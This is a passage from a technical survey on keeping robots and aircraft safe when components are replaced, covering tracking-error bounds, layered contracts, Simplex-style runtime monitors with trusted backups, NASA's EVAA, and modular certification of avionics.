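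Slowing the point down is another solution, though it too changes the planner. At 0.4 meters per second, the new controller's bound is 0.19 meters, which is small enough for the planner to route through the doorway again.

The bound covers every planner that uses the planning model, so replacing the planner doesn't change it, but replacing the controller does. If the new bound is 0.20 meters or less, the new contract refines the old one and the planner's engineers have nothing to do. If it's larger, they have to revisit everything that used the old bound, including obstacle margins and approved routes. They may also need better sensors, since Chen and colleagues' method requires a sensing range of at least the bound plus the planner's longest step. A heavier load or worn tires can also increase the bound, even if the software stays the same.

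FaSTrack does allow one easy replacement at the lower level. The controller from the game only has to act near the edge of the bound, so engineers can use any other controller the rest of the time, provided that they keep the one from the game and the rule for switching to it. This is a form of runtime assurance.

### Approximate simulation

The control theorists Antoine Girard and George Pappas had already developed a related method, approximate simulation, from an idea in computer science that one program simulates another if it can match every step the other takes. Physical machines can rarely match a simple model exactly, so approximate simulation only requires the two to stay within a fixed distance of each other. Girard and Pappas call the precise model "concrete" and the rough one "abstract" in *Approximate hierarchies of linear control systems* (2007). An interface converts commands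 for the abstract model into commands for the concrete one.

The proof depends on finding a simulation function V(x₁, x₂) of the two models' states. It must always be at least as large as the distance between their outputs, such as their positions. It must also shrink whenever it is larger than γ(u), an amount that grows with the size of the abstract model's command u. It follows that:

distance ≤ the larger of V at the start and γ(largest command)

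If V ever rose above that limit, it would have to do so at a time when it was shrinking, which is impossible.

FaSTrack is designed to find the tightest possible bound, but any function with these two properties gives a valid one. The resulting bound may be looser, but for linear systems a standard optimization program can find a suitable function without computing values across a huge grid. The bound also depends on the planner's largest command, so the planner's contract should include a limit on that command. A new planner that exceeds that limit would invalidate the bound.

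The original theory assumes there are no disturbances, so a change in the environment can invalidate its guarantee even when no component is replaced. Kurtz, Wensing and Lin (2020), in *Robust Approximate Simulation for Hierarchical Control of Linear Systems under Disturbances*, demonstrated the problem by simulating a robot in a narrow passageway. Without disturbances, the bound was 0.2258 and the robot followed its plan to the goal. When they added a steady push, like a constant wind, and kept the same bound, the robot left its supposedly safe region and hit the walls several times. Adding a term for the disturbance roughly tripled the bound, to 0.6767, and with this margin the planner found a more cautious path that got the robot to the goal.

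Later work covers more kinds of machine. Niu, Girard and Scarciotti (2026) write in *Approximate Simulation-based Hierarchical Control of Nonlinear Systems* that most existing results apply only to linear systems. Their method handles a broad class of nonlinear ones, but it involves solving partial differential equations, and their worked example is a power converter, not a robot. A Berkeley dissertation, *Robust Hierarchical Control with Connected Layers*, extends the error-bound approach to unknown delays and to motor behavior that the tracking model leaves out.

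Enlarging obstacles is enough when the robot only has to avoid collisions, but a mission may also require it to visit places in a certain order. For such missions, *Hierarchical synthesis of hybrid controllers from temporal logics specifications* derives a stricter mission for the abstract model. If the abstract path meets the stricter mission, every path within a distance δ of it meets the original. For a robot that has to visit the pharmacy and avoid the stairs, the stricter mission would shrink the pharmacy and enlarge the stairs by δ on every side.

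### Translating between levels with different clocks

An error bound connects two models of a machine, but the levels also run at different speeds. *A Contract Theory for Layered Control Architectures* (Mazo, Compton and colleagues, 2024) addresses both problems with vertical contracts, which connect levels that describe the same machine in different terms. Functions called transducers translate between the levels. A sampler reads a continuous path every T seconds and produces a list of positions. A quantizer replaces each position with the name of its region. An "eventifier" then deletes the repeats, so a minute of driving might become "ward, corridor, pharmacy".

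Translating upward only discards detail, but translating downward is harder because many continuous paths produce the same list. The downward translation is therefore a set, such as all the paths that stay within δ of the straight lines between the listed points. Mazo and colleagues require that translating a behavior up and back down produce a set containing the original behavior. A property proved at the upper level then holds at the lower one, loosened by whatever the two translations add.

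Their example is a two-wheeled robot that repeatedly visits a base, a gathering area and a charging station while avoiding dangerous regions. It has three levels:

| Level | Describes the robot by | Takes a step | Guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mission | Region names | When the robot enters a new region | An order of visits that fulfills the mission |
| Planning | A point's position and velocity | Every T seconds | The next region within 30 steps, with a margin of δ |
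| Control | Speeds, heading and motor torques | Continuously | A path within δ of the lines between the planner's points |

Each level's contract assumes that the level below makes the robot behave like the agreed simple model and that the signals from the level above have the agreed properties. Mazo and colleagues prove that if every level meets its own contract, the robot fulfills the mission, except to the extent that translation loosens it.

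In this example, δ comes from the difference between the two clocks. The planner's point changes velocity abruptly at each step, and the controller follows a smoothed version of its path. Along each axis, the largest gap between the two paths is:

δ = (3/32) × T × (largest change in velocity per step)

The appendix derives the bound with 3/32, and integrating the smoothed velocity gives the same result, but the main text also states it with 3/16. The planner's margin differs by a factor of two between these values, so anyone reusing the design should check which one their software contains.

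If the planner takes a step every 0.2 seconds and can change velocity by 0.5 meters per second each time, δ is about 0.9 centimeters. A new planner that takes a step every 0.4 seconds, with the same limit on each change, doubles δ to about 1.9 centimeters even though the controller is the same. Replacing the planner is therefore easy only if the new one keeps the old time step as well as the old model. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the controller follows the smoothed path perfectly, with no wind or modeling error. The controller's formula also divides by the robot's speed, so it doesn't work when the robot is stationary.

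A larger δ can affect more than one level. Before the robot sets out, the planning level works out which regions the robot can reach from which others within 30 steps while keeping the margin. A larger margin makes some of these moves impossible, and the engineers have to delete them from the mission planner's map. In the hospital, they would have to delete the doorway that closed for the motion planner. Otherwise the mission planner would keep ordering trips that the motion planner can't carry out.

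### Learned skills that only usually succeed

Many learned components have no useful worst-case bound, but developers can estimate how often they succeed. Cyrus Neary and colleagues built a form of contract based on such estimates in *Verifiable and Compositional Reinforcement Learning Systems* (2021) and developed it further in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning Systems via Compositionality* (2023). In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Neary and colleagues divide a task into subtasks and train a separate skill for each. A skill's contract specifies its permitted starting and ending states, a time limit and the minimum probability of success it must achieve from every permitted starting state.

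Two skills fit together if every state in which the first may end is a permitted starting state for the second. If five skills fit together in this way and each succeeds with a probability of at least 0.99, the whole task succeeds with a probability of at least:

0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99 ≈ 0.951

The probabilities can be multiplied even if the skills don't fail independently, because each skill's 0.99 holds from any permitted starting state, whatever happened earlier. Neary and colleagues also let a high-level planner choose the next skill. The planner treats each skill as a single step that succeeds with its guaranteed probability, and their theorem relates the success rate calculated this way to the real system's.

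Knowing each skill's average success rate is not enough to guarantee the success rate of a whole task. Suppose a task uses five skills that each succeed 99 percent of the time on average, but one of them, driving through a door, succeeds only 50 percent of the time from one corner of the room. The old door-opening skill rarely left the robot in that corner. Its replacement opens the door just as reliably but always leaves the robot there. The task's success rate falls to about 48 percent, although each skill has the same average as before. A contract that covers every starting state would have revealed the problem, because it could have guaranteed only a 50 percent success rate for driving through the door from that corner.

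The same multiplication gives the minimum guarantee for a replacement skill. If the whole task must succeed with a probability of at least 0.95 and the other four skills guarantee 0.99 each, the new skill must guarantee at least 0.989. A new skill that guarantees 0.97 would reduce the guarantee for the whole task to 0.932.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for the Compositional Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Heterogeneous Teams* (Klukas and Neary, 2026) extends the idea to teams of robots with different abilities. Its contracts also record how a subtask fits into the team's progress and which subtask should come next, but they don't specify which robot must do each subtask. Any robot or policy (a learned rule for choosing actions) that meets the contract can take over, and the rest of the team's argument stays the same. This assumes that the team does one subtask at a time and that idle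 robots stay out of the way. In the paper's main example, robots can share a square, so an idle robot can't block a doorway as a real one could.

That example is a maze in which a chess king, knight and rook press plates to open gates so that the king can reach a throne. The training program estimates how well each piece performs each subtask and changes the assignments during training. After about 940,000 training steps, the king succeeded at one plate 1 percent of the time and at the final move to the throne 55 percent of the time. The program switched the team to another route and later gave two of that route's plates to the knight. After 2.75 million steps, the estimated success rates for the six subtasks on the final route were between 0.98 and 1.00, and their product was about 0.96.

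Klukas and Neary also compared their method with three others on three cooperative grid games, with five training runs on each. Their teams completed the task in every final evaluation, while the other methods' reliability varied from game to game. In a timing test, comparable methods took about 7 to 11 times as long to train. Klukas and Neary's teams sometimes needed a few more moves, probably because they did their subtasks one after another.

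These results are encouraging for training but provide less evidence about replacement. The success rates are estimates from trial runs, and Klukas and Neary point out that they are not certified lower bounds for the worst starting state. Even for a single starting state, showing a success rate of at least 0.99 with 95 percent confidence takes 299 runs without a failure, and the contract covers every permitted starting state. When the program reused a policy for a similar subtask elsewhere in the maze, it trained and validated the policy further, so the experiments didn't test whether a policy works unchanged in a new position.

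## Runtime assurance: a trusted monitor around a replaceable controller

A learned skill can pass 299 trial runs in a row and fail the next one. Runtime assurance lets engineers use such a component anyway. A trusted program called the monitor watches the machine and hands control to a trusted backup controller before the untrusted one can cause harm. Engineers then have to prove properties of the monitor and the backup, but not of the component they want to replace.

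The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and others developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s. Its original purpose was software replacement. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes factories that kept outdated software because a faulty update could stop production. The standard protection was to run copies of a program on several computers and follow the majority, which created a problem the paper calls the upgrade paradox. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the improvement has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new version has a bug, the faulty version has the majority.

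Simplex lets the new version run alone, under supervision. Sha and his coauthors demonstrated it on an inverted pendulum, which falls over unless a controller keeps balancing it. Audience members could rewrite the control software while it ran and insert any bug they liked. Sha and his coauthors report that these changes could improve the pendulum's control but not degrade it. Seto, Krogh and colleagues (1998) applied the design to a semiconductor manufacturing process in *The simplex architecture for safe on-line control system upgrades*.

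### How Simplex works

A Simplex system has a main controller, a backup controller and a monitor, also known as the decision module. The main controller normally runs the machine and can be as complicated as its developers like. The backup is simpler and usually more cautious. Its engineers have proved that it can always keep the machine safe if it takes over in certain states, which make up the recoverable region. If the backup brakes a car, the recoverable region contains every combination of speed and distance from which the car would stop in time.

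At regular intervals, the monitor works out every state the machine could reach before the next check, whatever the main controller does. If all of those states are recoverable, the main controller stays in charge. Otherwise, the backup takes over immediately.

The safety proof is another induction over time. Suppose the machine is in the recoverable region at one check. If the main controller stays in charge, the machine will still be in the region at the next check, because the monitor has just confirmed that it cannot leave before then. If the backup takes over, it starts from a recoverable state and keeps the machine in the region. So a machine that starts in the region never leaves it. The proof depends on the monitor, the backup and the model of the machine, but not on how the main controller chooses its commands.

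Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, calls the principle "using simplicity to control complexity". The monitor only has to check that the machine could still recover after executing a command, not that the command is a good one. Sha's example is the Boeing 777. Its normal controller is sophisticated software written for that aircraft, and its secondary controller is based on the 747's control laws, which had been in use for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

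A new controller could jolt the machine when it takes over. To guard against this, the procedure from Sha and colleagues first gives the new controller live data and has it calculate commands that the machine doesn't follow. Once its output has settled, the system turns the old controller off and the new one on. If engineers replace several controllers at once and any switch fails, the system can return to the old set.

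### A vehicle approaching a wall

Suppose a vehicle is driving toward a wall at 10 meters per second. Its monitor checks every 0.1 seconds, its motors can accelerate it at 2 meters per second squared, and its backup brakes at 4 meters per second squared. In the worst case, the main controller accelerates as hard as possible until the next check. The vehicle travels 1.01 meters in that time and reaches 10.2 meters per second, and the backup then needs another 13.0 meters to stop. The monitor must therefore switch when the wall is about 14.0 meters away. In general, for speed v, checking interval T, acceleration a and braking b:

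switching distance = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)

The main controller's software doesn't appear in the formula, but the backup's braking and the machine's acceleration do.

| Change | Switching distance needed | Is the 14.0-meter rule still safe? |
|---|---|---|
| New main controller | 14.0 m | Yes |
| Backup brakes at 5 m/s² | 11.4 m | Yes, but it switches too early |
| Backup brakes at 3 m/s² | 18.4 m | No |
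| Motors accelerate at 3 m/s² | 14.3 m | No |
| Monitor checks every 0.2 s | 15.6 m | No |

With the weaker brakes and the old rule, the vehicle would hit the wall at 4 to 5 meters per second. As with the tracking error bound, worn tires or a heavy load could cause this without any change to the software. According to *RSimplex*, by Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha, physical failures can change how a machine moves so much that the original Simplex design no longer works. Their version adds a monitor for such changes and a backup designed to tolerate them.

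Replacing the main controller is safe only if the new controller's commands stay within the limits that the monitor assumes. Suppose the motors can deliver an acceleration of 3 meters per second squared, but the engineers used 2 in the formula because the old controller never commanded more. A new controller that used the motors' full power could hit the wall. *SOTER* (Desai, Ghosh and colleagues, 2019) states this condition explicitly. Its proof treats the main controller as a black box but requires a complete list of the commands the controller might give. It's safest to base that list on what the hardware can do.

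Engineers can make the backup replaceable too, but this requires a more complicated monitor. Before the vehicle follows a command from the main controller, the backup must produce a complete plan for stopping safely afterward, and the monitor checks that plan against the model of the vehicle. If the plan passes, the vehicle follows the command and the monitor stores the plan. If it fails, the vehicle follows the last plan that passed. A bad new backup would make the vehicle stop too often but wouldn't make it crash, if the model is correct and a trusted component carries out the stored plan.

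### Monitors at several levels

Engineers may want to replace a component at any level of a layered robot, and it isn't clear where to put the monitors. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) rejects both a single Simplex wrapper around the whole control system and separate, independent wrappers around each level. A single wrapper makes the monitor and the backup hard to design and verify, while independent wrappers can't guarantee properties that depend on several levels at once.

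Phan and colleagues use the example of a simulated rover that has to visit a list of targets without running out of power. It has no map of obstacles or power stations. When the battery is low, the mission level's backup sends the rover back to the last station it passed. This is safe only if the navigation level can get it there on the remaining charge. Navigation's normal controller doesn't guarantee this, but its backup does, because it retraces the recorded path. So when the mission level switches to its backup, navigation has to switch as well. Phan and colleagues call this coordinated switching, and they implement it by connecting the two monitors directly.

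Contracts supply the switching rule. Navigation's contract says that the trip back will use at most 1 + ε times the energy the rover has used since the station. The mission monitor switches when the battery level falls to the sum of four amounts:

- the most energy the rover could use before the next check
- the energy to drive back over that last stretch
- the energy to turn around
- (1 + ε) × the energy used since the last station

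The first three came to about 5.6 units of a 100-unit battery, and ε was zero because the simulation had no steering or measurement errors. The rover turned back with 29.07 units left and reached the station with 0.07.

The proof allowed engineers to replace the normal controller at either level without changing the monitors. But replacing navigation's backup with one that used just 1 percent more energy would have left the rover stranded, unless engineers also increased ε in the mission level's monitor. The proof that a monitor works at one level can therefore depend on a backup at the level below.

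SOTER, a framework from Desai and colleagues, makes it easier to build many wrappers. A programmer supplies the main controller, the backup and the safety conditions, and the compiler generates the monitor. Desai and colleagues used it on a surveillance drone with separate wrappers for the motion planner, the controller that flies between waypoints and the battery. They proved that the drone has all three guarantees if each wrapper meets its own conditions and no two wrappers write to the same output. They left coordinated switching to future work.

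SOTER's monitor looks two checking intervals ahead, because the backup might not run until one interval after the switch. For the vehicle approaching the wall, this would increase the switching distance from 14.0 to 15.6 meters. SOTER returns control to the main controller only when no sequence of commands could make the machine unsafe within the next two intervals.

In one test, the drone's untrusted flight controller took an average of 10 seconds to fly a route between four points but could hit obstacles. The backup controller, which Desai and colleagues generated with FaSTrack, took 24 seconds. With SOTER switching between the two, the drone took 14 seconds.

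They also ran 104 hours of simulated flight, covering about 1,500 kilometers. The backups took over 109 times, and the main controllers were in control more than 96 percent of the time. The drone still crashed 34 times. In every crash, the monitor had triggered the switch, but the computer didn't run the backup soon enough. Desai and colleagues believe a real-time operating system, which can guarantee when a program runs, would prevent these crashes. That's plausible, but they didn't test it.

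The crashes also show a risk of replacing the main controller. If it shares a processor with the backup, a replacement that needs more computing time could delay the backup, even though nobody changed the backup or the monitor. The suggested safeguards in the 1995 design were to give the backup a higher priority or to track how much processor time the other programs use. Sha lists running on time among the properties that engineers must verify, along with protecting the trusted parts from faults in the untrusted ones.

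Another option is to keep the controller but make it respond faster when the machine is in trouble. In *Physics-Aware Mixed-Criticality Systems Design via End-to-End Verification of CPS* (2024), Wilson, Al Arafat and colleagues simulated a race car that crashed at high speed because its controller could take up to 130 milliseconds to respond. Cutting this maximum to 91 milliseconds whenever the car strayed too far from the center line prevented the crashes. The car needed the faster response for an average of 1.5 seconds per 100-second run.

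### NASA's architecture for aircraft

NASA's Expandable Variable-Autonomy Architecture (EVAA) grew out of a system for F-16 fighters. If a pilot is about to fly into the ground, that system takes control at the last moment, performs a recovery maneuver and hands control back. According to Hook and Skoog's *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, the US Air Force installed it in 2014 and 2015. NASA credits it with saving 11 pilots. The main controller here is a human, but the same logic applies when it is software.

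EVAA has several monitors, each responsible for one danger, such as hitting the ground, hitting another aircraft or leaving the permitted airspace. Hook and Skoog argue that several simple monitors are more robust and easier to verify than one complex monitor. When two monitors call for different maneuvers at the same time, a component called the Moral Compass gives control to the one guarding against the worst consequence. NASA's *Resilient Autonomy Project Develops EVAA Software* gives the order of priority as people, property, then the mission, so EVAA may sacrifice an uncrewed aircraft to avoid hitting a piloted one.

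Flight tests began in May 2017. Skoog, in *Trustworthy Autonomy Development & Flight Demonstration*, describes a test with conflicting requirements to follow waypoints, stay out of a no-fly zone and avoid a 600-foot obstacle. Skoog lists resolving these conflicts as an accomplishment but gives no success rate.

A later version was supposed to fly on a 120-pound drone, but the pandemic prevented the flights, so the team used simulators. NASA says the software avoided midair collisions at a rate far better than the standards then under consideration for small drones. It also says the forced-landing system did at least as well in rural and wilderness areas as a human pilot keeping the aircraft in sight. These simulator results are weaker evidence than the F-16's service record, though that record covers only one of EVAA's monitors on one type of aircraft.

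EVAA's developers also wanted to move it from one aircraft to another. Skoog's *Traveler Trustworthy Autonomy* lists isolating the aircraft's performance model from the other software as a design principle, and *Resilient Autonomy in the Face of Adversity* (2021) describes a software layer that contains everything specific to the aircraft. The monitors request maneuvers in general terms, and a separate component translates these requests for the existing autopilot.

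This reduces the work of changing aircraft, but engineers still have to redo the performance measurements, which is equivalent to recalculating the 14.0 meters. Before EVAA can act by itself on a new aircraft, an operator triggers its avoidance maneuvers by hand so that engineers can measure the aircraft's response and predict how much space each maneuver needs.

### Machines that can't stop, and monitors that disagree

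Braking is a convenient backup because a stopped vehicle can usually wait for help. But an airplane can't stop in midair, and a car that stops in a highway lane may cause a crash. In these cases, the backup has to take the machine somewhere it can stay safely. SOTER's battery monitor, for example, always reserves enough charge for the drone to land from its greatest height. A backup that has to find a landing site is much more complicated than one that brakes, so trusting it is harder to justify.

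Simplex is also unsuited to guaranteeing that a machine will eventually do something, because the monitor checks only a short time ahead. But Phan and colleagues show that Simplex can enforce a deadline. If the rover's backups can finish the mission within a known time, the monitor can switch to them while that much time remains. This version requires a map of the targets and every obstacle.

Frequent switching is mostly a performance problem. A controller that keeps heading for the wall could trigger the brakes repeatedly without breaking the safety guarantee. SOTER's rule for returning control limits this switching, since the main controller then keeps control for at least one interval, but engineers have to choose the interval and the region for returning control. A long interval makes the drone overcautious, and a wide region can make it switch more often. A replacement controller can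 also be much worse than the old one and remain safe only because the backup is in control most of the time. Engineers should therefore compare how often the backup takes over before and after a replacement.

Conflicts between monitors are harder to resolve. SOTER's proof doesn't cover two wrappers that control the same output. Component-based Simplex proves that its monitors work together, but only for interactions that the engineers have written into the contracts. EVAA's ranking can always select one monitor's maneuver, but the ranking alone doesn't guarantee that this maneuver avoids the danger the other monitor detected. For example, climbing to clear a hill could take the aircraft toward another aircraft. Ten monitors form 45 pairs, and replacing one monitor means rechecking the nine pairs that include it.

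### Learned controllers and learned perception

Recent work on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 for testing experimental flight software, is close to the replacement that Simplex was designed for. The aircraft has a runtime assurance system called Guardrails. Aerospace America reported in 2025 that human pilots had tried and failed to break its limits on location, altitude and g-force. The first phase of a 2025 project then replaced the human with an AI pilot in simulation, and Guardrails kept the aircraft safe even when the AI attempted unsafe maneuvers. The project also added new safety metrics for AI pilots, so the pilot wasn't the only thing that changed. Flight tests were still to come.

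Replacing a learned perception system is much riskier, because the monitor and the backup often rely on the same sensor data as the main controller. Desai and colleagues assume that the drone's state estimate is accurate within known bounds. If the sensor data place a wall 1 meter farther away than it is, the monitor and the backup can both work perfectly and the vehicle can still hit the wall at up to 2.8 meters per second. Engineers can correct for a known maximum error of 1 meter by switching to the backup 1 meter earlier, but no margin helps if a new detector doesn't see the wall at all. They therefore can't replace a perception component that the monitor uses as freely as they can replace the main controller.

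One option is to give the monitor separate sensors, ideally of a different kind, so that a single error is less likely to affect both the monitor and the controller. EVAA checks its inputs for consistency over time and has a second switch for when those checks find a problem.

In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose changing what perception reports. Their research agenda for machines that use foundation models, such as large language models and vision-language models, puts a Simplex layer around the learned controller. It also requires perception to report its uncertainty, the conditions under which its output is reliable and, when it can't identify something, "unknown". A monitor could then respond to an "unknown" report by switching to the backup. This would help when the detector reports that it can't identify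 something, but not when it reports with high confidence that the road is clear and the road isn't. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that perception alone can't eliminate the uncertainty, and they treat its description of the world as something to check.

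## Interactions that interface specifications leave out

Contracts, error bounds and monitors all describe a component by what crosses its interfaces, such as a planned path or a brake command. Aircraft regulators have traditionally wanted more. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies only complete aircraft, engines and propellers, and examines everything else as part of one of these. In *Modular Certification* (2001), the computer scientist John Rushby asked whether regulators could certify components separately, and began with a case where they can't.

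Concorde's tires had two obvious interfaces with the rest of the aircraft. They carried its weight along the runway and gave off heat inside it after the wheels retracted. A contract for the tires would cover both, along with strength and grip. It wouldn't mention the fuel tanks in the wings, even though a disintegrating tire can puncture them. The same tires might pose no such danger on another aircraft, so engineers have to examine the tires and the aircraft together.

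Rushby concluded that separate certification is infeasible for components in general, and narrowed the question to programs that share computers on one aircraft. The main example is a pair of controllers, one for an engine and one for its thrust reverser, which redirects the engine's thrust forward to slow the aircraft after landing. In a later talk, *Modular Certification Research Activities*, Rushby lists three ways in which one component can harm another:

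- It corrupts or takes over something both use, such as memory or processor time.
- It sends bad data or breaks the agreed protocol.
- It creates a hazard through the physical machine. The reverser's doors, for example, must not move while the engine is producing more than idle thrust.

A contract about data covers only the messages that controllers send each other. For example, doors could open at the wrong moment even if neither controller sent the other a wrong message.

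In *Beyond Integration*, Rushby also distinguishes composability from compositionality. Composability means that a component keeps its properties when engineers put it into a larger system. Compositionality means that engineers can derive the system's properties from those of its components. The delivery robot's planner shows composability if it finds a path in 50 milliseconds on a test bench and still does so when it shares a processor with a video recorder. Subtracting the controller's 20 centimeters from the planner's 50 to get 30 is an example of compositionality, and the result is valid only if both figures still hold after installation. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (2011) adds monotonicity, which anyone who buys a better component is probably relying on. It means that replacing a component with one that has more good properties never makes the system lose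 a property.

### Contracts for components that have failed

Verification shows that things work correctly, but Rushby points out that certification must also show that they can't go badly wrong while other things are going wrong. Each component therefore needs a normal contract and one or more abnormal ones. For example, the reverser's controller normally uses data from the engine controller, but it checks that the data are recent and intact, and does something safe if they aren't. It may still have to assume that the engine itself stays under control, which the engine's own certification has to establish anyway.

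Engineers then verify three classes of property. Safe function means the component does its job safely under every combination of faults they have listed as possible. True guarantees means the component meets at least one of its normal or abnormal contracts under those same faults. Controlled failure means a fault in one component doesn't cause a worse fault in another.

Engineers check controlled failure by ranking the guarantees, with 0 for normal operation and higher numbers for worse conditions. If a component's internal faults are no worse than level 1 and its neighbors all deliver level 1 or better, it must also deliver level 1 or better. For example, an engine controller might lose a sensor and be unable to report thrust, though it still controls the engine, which puts it at level 1. The reverser's controller then can't tell whether opening the doors is safe, so it locks them, which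 is also level 1. Under the rule, the engine controller should stay at level 1. But if its programmers made it treat locked doors as a serious fault and shut down the engine, it drops to level 2, and the aircraft loses an engine because of a lost sensor. Because each component's guarantee depends on its neighbors' guarantees, the reasoning is circular and needs the same kind of induction over time as the planner and controller that relied on each other.

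A replacement must also meet the contracts that cover abnormal conditions, such as a crash. Gamar and colleagues' sidewalk robot cuts its motors when valid commands stop arriving. If a planner stops sending commands when it crashes, the robot stops. Its replacement might plan just as well but rely on a separate program that keeps resending its latest command. If that planner freezes, the program continues to send valid commands and the robot keeps driving.

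Even a sensible improvement can let a failure spread from one component to another. For example, a team might make the planner wait for the motor chip to acknowledge each command, so that no command gets lost. If the motor chip then fails, the planner stops too. Rushby recommends that no component let another control its progress.

### Accidents without a failed component

The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that systems are prone to catastrophe when their parts are tightly coupled and interact in complex ways. The engineer Nancy Leveson makes the related objection that safety is a property of the whole system, and that accidents can happen even when every part works as specified. In *Improving Hazard Analysis and Certification of Integrated Modular Avionics*, Fleming and Leveson raise this objection against Rushby's framework and others.

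Their main example, from the engineers Bartley and Lingberg, is a signal that reports "flaps extended" to other programs on an aircraft. Flaps are surfaces that extend from the wings for takeoff and landing. The signal could mean that the flaps have left their stowed position, which happens almost as soon as they start to move. It could mean that they have reached their first fixed position, which takes 5 to 10 seconds. It could also report the position of the pilot's lever, in which case the signal would be wrong if the hydraulics had failed.

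The thrust reverser's controller needs the flap signal as soon as the flaps leave their stowed position, because air from the reverser can damage them. The crew needs it when the flaps are fully in position, because their task isn't complete until then. If the flap engineers change the rule for when the signal is sent, the interface document stays the same, because the signal keeps the same name and bits. A company that uses this document to decide whether the change affects anyone else would conclude that it doesn't. A Boeing 747's flaps once retracted during takeoff because of false signals about its thrust reversers. Engineers had missed this possibility when they amended the retraction logic.

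The interface document was arguably a poor contract because it did not define "extended". If it had, the change would have broken the contract and someone would have noticed. But the people best placed to realize that the definition matters work on the reverser and the cockpit display, and the flap engineers may not know who uses their signal.

Fleming and Leveson also argue that deriving system properties solely from component properties may conflict with emergence, the principle that a whole has properties its parts lack. Rushby is skeptical of this idea and, in *On Emergent Misbehavior*, attributes failures described as emergent to ignorance of what the system requires, how each component can behave and how the components interact. The two positions are closer in practice than this suggests, because Rushby accepts that physical coupling requires an analysis of the whole system, and Fleming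 and Leveson's method ends by assigning constraints to individual components. They seem to differ mainly over how much engineers can settle before they know what the rest of the aircraft will be.

Bate and Kelly, in *Architectural Considerations in the Certification of Modular Systems*, favor modular safety cases but write that safety is "a whole system, rather than a 'sum of parts', property", so engineers shouldn't expect to get a complete safety argument by simply joining the components' arguments. Interactions need their own argument. Ideally, engineers can argue once, from the design of the shared computer, that programs don't interfere with each other by accident. They can't do this for intended interactions, because those depend on which programs are installed. Replacing a component can therefore reopen that part of the argument even if the new component meets its contract.

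### A replacement that gives away a secret

The replacement result in contract algebra relies on checking behaviors one at a time, so it doesn't hold for requirements that concern the whole set of behaviors.

Suppose the delivery robot sometimes carries medicine and can reach a clinic by a left or a right path. The old planner chooses at random, so a thief who watches the robot learns nothing about its load. A new planner always takes the left path with medicine, perhaps because it is smoother, and the right path with anything else. Every trip it makes is one the old planner could have made, so by the usual definition it refines the old planner. But the thief can now tell from the path whether the robot is carrying medicine.

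*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) defines hyperproperties as requirements on whole sets of behaviors, such as a limit on average response time over all runs. If a contract allows response times of up to 300 milliseconds and the old planner averaged 100, a new planner that always takes 300 satisfies the contract but triples the average.

Clarkson and Schneider prove that refinement does preserve one class of these requirements, which they call safety hyperproperties. One example is "The robot takes the same path whatever it carries." Any violation shows up in a pair of trips, and refinement can't create such a pair because it only removes trips from the permitted set. The clinic could write this requirement into the planner's contract, but that would rule out the old random planner, which was also secure.

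Another remedy is a stricter definition of refinement. In *Preserving Secrecy under Refinement*, Alur, Černý and Zdancewic allow an implementation to leak a secret only if its specification does. In *Generalized Security-Preserving Refinement for Concurrent Systems*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2025) developed a test of whether refinement preserves security when programs run at the same time. They applied it to message queues in ARINC 653, a standard for operating systems that isolate programs sharing a computer. In their simplified version, a sender gets an error when the receiver's queue is full. The receiver can therefore signal the sender by letting the queue fill, even if the security policy forbids messages in that direction. Ordinary refinement accepts the queue with or without this error. Sun and colleagues found two such hidden channels in the multicore standard, both already known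 from the single-core version, and proved a revised design secure. Their proof doesn't cover information leaked through timing.

### Two detectors that miss the same person

Suppose the delivery robot has two pedestrian detectors, one using a camera and the other a laser scanner, and it stops if either reports a person. Each detector misses 1 person in 1,000. If the misses are independent, the robot fails to detect 1 person in a million.

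The company then replaces the laser detector with a second camera-based one that misses only 1 person in 2,000, fewer than its contract allows. Half of those misses happen in low sun, when the first camera misses the same people. At least 1 person in 4,000 now goes undetected by both detectors, 250 times as many as before, which makes the robot much more dangerous.

The correct calculation is:

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first has missed)

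Separate contracts don't include the last term. Without it, the two miss rates guarantee only that the pair misses no more people than the better detector alone, which misses 1 in 2,000. A detector's average miss rate doesn't hold in every condition, for example in low sun, unlike the guaranteed success rates that Neary and colleagues multiplied.

*Composing Safe Systems* (Rushby, 2011) examines a common safeguard called a self-checking pair, in which two identical processors do the same calculation and shut down if their results differ. This catches a random fault in one processor, but not a bad input that reaches both, because both compute the same wrong answer. Rushby notes that having different teams write the same program doesn't ensure independence either.

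Multiplying probabilities is valid for one useful kind of pair, a complicated component watched by a simple monitor that engineers think may be perfect, meaning that it will never fail however long it runs. Rushby's *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* describes a result that lets them multiply the component's failure probability by the probability that the monitor is imperfect. If the component fails once in 1,000 uses and the monitor has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, the pair fails at most about once in 100,000 uses. This works because the monitor is either perfect for every use or imperfect for every use, so it can't be imperfect only on the uses that are difficult for the component. But the 1 in 100 is a judgment, and a monitor can also cause trouble by raising false alarms.

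### What partitioning removes

Partitioning limits interference between components that share a computer or network. The operating system keeps each program out of the others' memory and reserves processor time for each. On a network, separate devices limit when a component can transmit, so a faulty one can't block the others' messages. Rushby's goal is that a failed component can affect the others only in ways its specified interfaces allow.

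An integration framework is an architecture that enforces such properties without relying on the components to cooperate. It provides composability even when some components are faulty. Desai and colleagues' simulated drone needed the kind of protection that partitioning processor time provides, because its backup controller sometimes ran too late.

The Time-Triggered Architecture, a framework built around fixed communication schedules, may also save integration time. Rushby reports that getting car engines and gearboxes from different plants to work together typically took months, but only a few hours with this architecture. Rushby calls this an anecdote, and it concerns integration effort, not the safety of the resulting cars.

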